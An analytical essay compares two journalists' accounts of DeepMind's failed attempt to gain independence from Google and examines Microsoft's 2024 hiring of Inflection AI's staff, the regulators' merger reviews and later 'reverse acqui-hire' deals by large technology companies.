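DeepMind did not deny the talks in its reply to The Verge. It said it had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group", a milder description than Olson's of an attempt to break away, and that it still had "operational autonomy". The founders had wanted outsiders to control AGI, but oversight of DeepMind's work would go to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a body "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", in Olson's words. Suleyman had a seat on the council, according to Tech Brew.

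Olson attributes Google's change of mind partly to the departure of Larry Page, its co-founder. Page believed in AGI, had formed a close bond with Hassabis during the sale and trusted him to work independently. His protection of DeepMind weakened as he withdrew from running the company. Olson assumes that Pichai delivered the refusal, but she told Keen she did not know which executive did.

### Mallaby's account, and whether the two stories are connected

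Olson and Mallaby agree that DeepMind's founders distrusted control of AGI by a single company, spent years seeking a legal remedy, and failed because Google would not give up control. They describe the proposed board differently. Olson emphasises eminent outsiders, especially former politicians, while Mallaby describes a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent members. Google could not have outvoted the other members, but it would have kept a third of the seats, which is closer to the structures within Alphabet that DeepMind discussed than to full separation from Google. The two accounts may describe different stages of a long negotiation.

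Olson and Mallaby also differ on Suleyman's importance. In her interviews, Olson usually speaks of "the founders" together, but describes the refusal as given to Hassabis. Mallaby gives Suleyman a leading part in the campaign. Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls his book in part "a portrait of a remarkable human", meaning Hassabis. Because he focused on Hassabis and spent so many hours with him, he had little reason to exaggerate the role of an estranged colleague. But he also drew on Suleyman, who had strong reason to stress it. Suleyman's own public account is modest. He told Hoffman that "we" had tried to design a legal structure for DeepMind that would build in more oversight, and he did not claim the idea as his own.

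If Mallaby is right, the independence plan lost the business meant to help fund it when Google took over DeepMind Health, and then lost one of its main advocates when Suleyman went on leave. Page stepped down from Alphabet in December 2019, days before Suleyman announced his move to Google. Hassabis had to continue the negotiations without either of them.

Neither Olson nor Mallaby is known to have blamed the plan's failure on Suleyman's removal, and the evidence for that explanation is weak. The talks continued for about sixteen months after he announced his departure, and Google objected over money, which would still have been an issue if he had stayed. His absence may have weakened DeepMind's negotiating position, but no one has produced evidence that Google removed him for that reason or that he would have won the argument by staying.

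DeepMind's autonomy was in question again in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that employees in London felt a constant "background pressure" as work moved to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under its new leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

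## Inflection AI, the Microsoft deal and merger review

Olson writes that Suleyman saw more promise in language models than Hassabis did when they were at DeepMind. He could act on that view once he founded Inflection AI in March 2022 with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Two years later Microsoft hired him and nearly all his staff without buying the company. Olson thought Microsoft had found a way to avoid review by the competition authorities. Several of those authorities have since explained their views of the deal.

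### The chatbot and the deal

Suleyman first planned an AI "chief of staff" that would manage a person's work and private life, according to Robison (2024) in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*. In May 2023, Inflection launched a more modest product called Pi, a free chatbot that offered conversation and friendly advice. The company trained its own language models for Pi and advertised the chatbot's emotional intelligence as much as its accuracy. That year, Inflection raised $1.3 billion in a single round, with Microsoft among its investors.

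The fullest account of the deal comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The deal had several parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and almost all of them accepted.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
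- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the engineers for a transition period.

The CMA removed the prices from its published decision. Meyer (2024), in *Big AI's 'reverse acqui-hire' deals get more scrutiny*, puts the licensing fees at $650 million. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome", and Bloomberg News reported that they would get their money back. But $650 million is half of what Inflection raised in 2023, so the fees alone could not have repaid everyone in cash. Olson speculated that much of the investment may have been cloud credits, which could go back to Microsoft. That would close some of the gap, as would any unspent cash.

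The structure matters because the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, an American merger law, generally requires a company buying shares or assets above a set value ($119.5 million in 2024) to notify the government and wait before completing the deal. Employees don't count as assets. An exclusive licence can, because it shuts out everyone else, but a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't. A company can therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars hiring a team and licensing its work without having to notify anyone. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, describes this as an increasingly common way for large technology companies to secure scarce talent.

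Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the companies had to report them to regulators. According to an article published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the test concerns future competition, so a start-up's potential may count for more than its current market share.

### Olson's column of March 2024

Olson's column came out the week of the announcement, and Advisor Perspectives, a website for financial advisers, reprinted it. She called hiring the staff instead of buying the company a "clever sleight of hand" and thought it sounded like "an acquisition wrapped up in a hiring spree". She did not use the term acqui-hire. Meyer calls the arrangement a "reverse acqui-hire", because in a traditional acqui-hire the buyer purchases the company.

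Olson had no direct evidence of Microsoft's motive. Microsoft told the CMA that it had ruled out buying Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi, its users or its brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some showed additional motives, which the CMA redacted. It is plausible that Microsoft wanted to avoid review, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

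Olson acknowledged that she was guessing at Hoffman's role. He had sold LinkedIn to Microsoft, sat on its board and brokered the meetings that led to its investment in OpenAI, so she thought he "may well have been pivotal". The night before the announcement, she saw him leave a Paris conference for a private meeting with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. This is weak evidence of his role because the letter of intent was by then more than two weeks old, and Microsoft's board papers on the deal dated from 12 March. Robison also raised Hoffman's conflict of interest, but neither journalist established what he did.

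Her other conjecture, that joining Microsoft "may have been the plan all along", looks less likely, because Inflection seems to have changed course. In January 2024 it still had a product roadmap running to 2026 and was starting a business for corporate customers. It had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters. A source whose name the CMA withheld said that Inflection had considered selling to businesses, but that Suleyman wanted something else, and the company then settled on the deal.

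Olson made one clear factual error in the column when she wrote that Microsoft had managed to "side-step antitrust probes" into its purchases of the games company Activision Blizzard and the speech software company Nuance. The Activision deal went through some of the most intensive merger investigations of recent years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop it in December 2022, and the CMA blocked it in April 2023. Microsoft completed the purchase that October, after agreeing to sell the cloud streaming rights for Activision's games outside Europe to a rival, Ubisoft. The FTC's appeal was still in progress when Olson wrote. She may have meant that Microsoft overcame the opposition.

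Olson also overstated what Inflection's legal form required. She wrote that the law bound the company, as a public benefit corporation, to rank its effect on society and the environment equally with its business duties. Under the law of Delaware, where most American start-ups of this kind incorporate, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but they need not give these equal weight. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Inflection's shareholders were investors who Hoffman said had just had a good outcome.

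This weakens her description of the safeguard but helps her larger argument. She ended with her usual point about humanitarian founders, that the "one logical outcome" of their work was to strengthen the established technology companies. Suleyman had wanted an ethics board at DeepMind and chose a public benefit corporation for Inflection, and neither gave anyone outside the company the power to stop what followed. But Google withheld the independence that DeepMind's founders wanted, whereas Suleyman ran Inflection and chose to leave it. Olson's description of founders as "caught in a system" therefore fits DeepMind better than Inflection.

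### Whether the deal escaped review

Olson predicted that regulators would "probably take note", and they did. Outside the United States, Inflection's small size protected the deal more than its unusual structure did.

The CMA can review a merger only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. Microsoft argued that it had acquired "bare assets", such as workers and a licence, which any employer could obtain on the open market. It said that its new employees had resigned individually and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection also kept Pi and remained free to develop it.

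The CMA looked at the substance of the deal. An AI product soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so the team is the core of the business. Microsoft gained a group with shared knowledge, existing projects and established ways of working, which it could not have built by hiring the same number of engineers separately. The payment for the waiver also weakened Microsoft's argument, since the job offers depended on it. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have made the deal a merger even without the licence.

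The CMA also had to show that the merged business supplied at least 25% of some product in the UK. Copilot and Pi each accounted for less than 5% of British web visits to 14 selected chatbots. The CMA reached a combined figure of 60–70% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in it in 2019. Without ChatGPT, the combined share would have fallen below the threshold on this measure. This limits the precedent, because a company with a smaller share of the market could hire a whole start-up and fall outside the CMA's powers.

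The European Commission (2024) also regarded the deal as a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger, and thought it had transferred Inflection's market position to Microsoft. The deal fell below the EU's notification thresholds, but seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) notes that critics had considered such referrals regulatory overreach, while the Commission saw them as a defence against large companies buying start-ups to shut them down.

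Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar result on different grounds. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the deal a "de facto takeover" worth more than €400 million. It closed the case because Pi had too few German users.

Regulators in Brussels and Germany would have faced the same obstacles to reviewing an outright purchase of Inflection. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the Dutch authority, ACM, blamed turnover thresholds that miss valuable start-ups with little revenue, and asked for the power to call in smaller deals. In the United States, buying a company valued at $4 billion would ordinarily have required notification, so Olson's "sleight of hand" describes the American position much better than the European one.

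The FTC began asking about the deal in June 2024. Microsoft replied that it was "confident" it had complied with its duty to report transactions, GeekWire reported. The agency has not announced any finding on Inflection. A wider investigation of Microsoft, which also covers its cloud business, began in the last weeks of the Biden administration and has continued under President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*.

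### Whether Inflection was a serious rival

Olson accused Microsoft of "blasting smaller contenders out of existence so they're no longer a threat". She believed Inflection was close to building something as good as ChatGPT and on track to surpass the free version. The CMA partly agreed about the technology, finding Pi broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy.

The CMA disagreed that Inflection posed much of a competitive threat. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by British web visits, and its traffic barely grew in the first four months of the year while many rivals gained users. Competitors told the CMA that Pi's emotional intelligence put little pressure on them, and the CMA thought they could easily copy its features if customers wanted them. None of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models named anything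 that made them more attractive than the alternatives. The CMA cleared the deal at the first stage, where even a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition would have led to a deeper investigation.

The traffic figures leave out phone apps. The Dutch authority also had a more favourable view of Pi, saying that its success had brought rapid growth and that Microsoft might have eliminated an innovative newcomer. But the authority was explaining why it had wanted an investigation, whereas the CMA had carried one out.

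The journalist Gary Rivlin, in his 2025 book *AI Valley*, also describes Inflection as commercially weak. Olson recognised part of the problem, noting that Suleyman had told Bloomberg the company lacked a business model. She put more weight on the cost of computing and talent, which she thought most companies developing advanced AI could not afford without a tech giant's backing. The two explanations are compatible, because Inflection was giving away an expensive product and had too few users for subscriptions to be likely to fund its next model. But if the main problem was that people preferred other chatbots, the deal was closer to hiring a struggling rival's team than to crushing a promising competitor.

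There is a reasonable case that deals like this do no harm. Microsoft argued that competition for staff is part of a healthy labour market, and that teams also leave large companies to found start-ups, some of which become strong competitors. Meyer saw the hire as a way for Microsoft to avoid depending too much on OpenAI, and a second serious developer inside Microsoft could add competition. A broad definition of a merger also has drawbacks. Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer quoted by Steptoe, feared that "a vast number of companies" would have to check whether their hiring counted as one.

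The labour market argument is the least convincing, because employers do not ordinarily pay a competitor for permission to hire almost all of its staff. The CMA's clearance covers only the loss of Inflection. Olson also worried about the effect of the largest companies absorbing one promising start-up after another, which a review of a single small deal is poorly suited to test.

### Later deals of the same kind

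Other large companies soon made similar arrangements:

- Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of the start-up Adept, and other key staff in June 2024, and paid to license Adept's technology.
- Google hired the co-founders of the chatbot company Character.AI that August and bought non-exclusive rights to its technology, as *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* describes. In July 2025 it hired the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and took a $2 billion licence after OpenAI's attempt to buy the company fell apart, according to Evans (2025).
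- Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, in June 2025, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. This was a looser match, because Meta bought a stake.
- Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq in 2025 and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, values the deal at $17 billion.

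American officials have become more suspicious of these deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure that companies were not avoiding merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). On 4 February three senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department that the practice "appears to be a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny". By September the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to evade such scrutiny, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026).

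Olson identified the pattern early, in a column that appeared three months before the Adept deal and almost two years before Ferguson's remarks. It is still unsettled whether she was also right about the motive, because an investigation alone doesn't establish it and the Nvidia case will depend on Nvidia's own documents.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Olson expected the hire to help Microsoft "maintain pole position in the AI arms race", as long as it kept finding new ways to capture the best people. She singled out Simonyan as "a major coup". But Microsoft's lead in early 2024 depended on OpenAI. In the CMA's figures for that February, ChatGPT had at least twelve times as many British web visits as Copilot, the product Suleyman's team went to work on.

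The terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI also limited Suleyman's ability to break new ground for most of his first 18 months at the company, according to a Bloomberg interview with him (2025), and only a revised agreement allowed him to announce new goals of his own. He had the staff and Microsoft's money during that period, so talent was not the only constraint. Olson's column did not consider that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI might restrict what it could do with the team it had taken from Inflection.

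Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI. On his website, he describes its mission as building "state of the art AI models" and creating "humanist superintelligence for everyone". In November 2026 he published ten practical steps for containing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.
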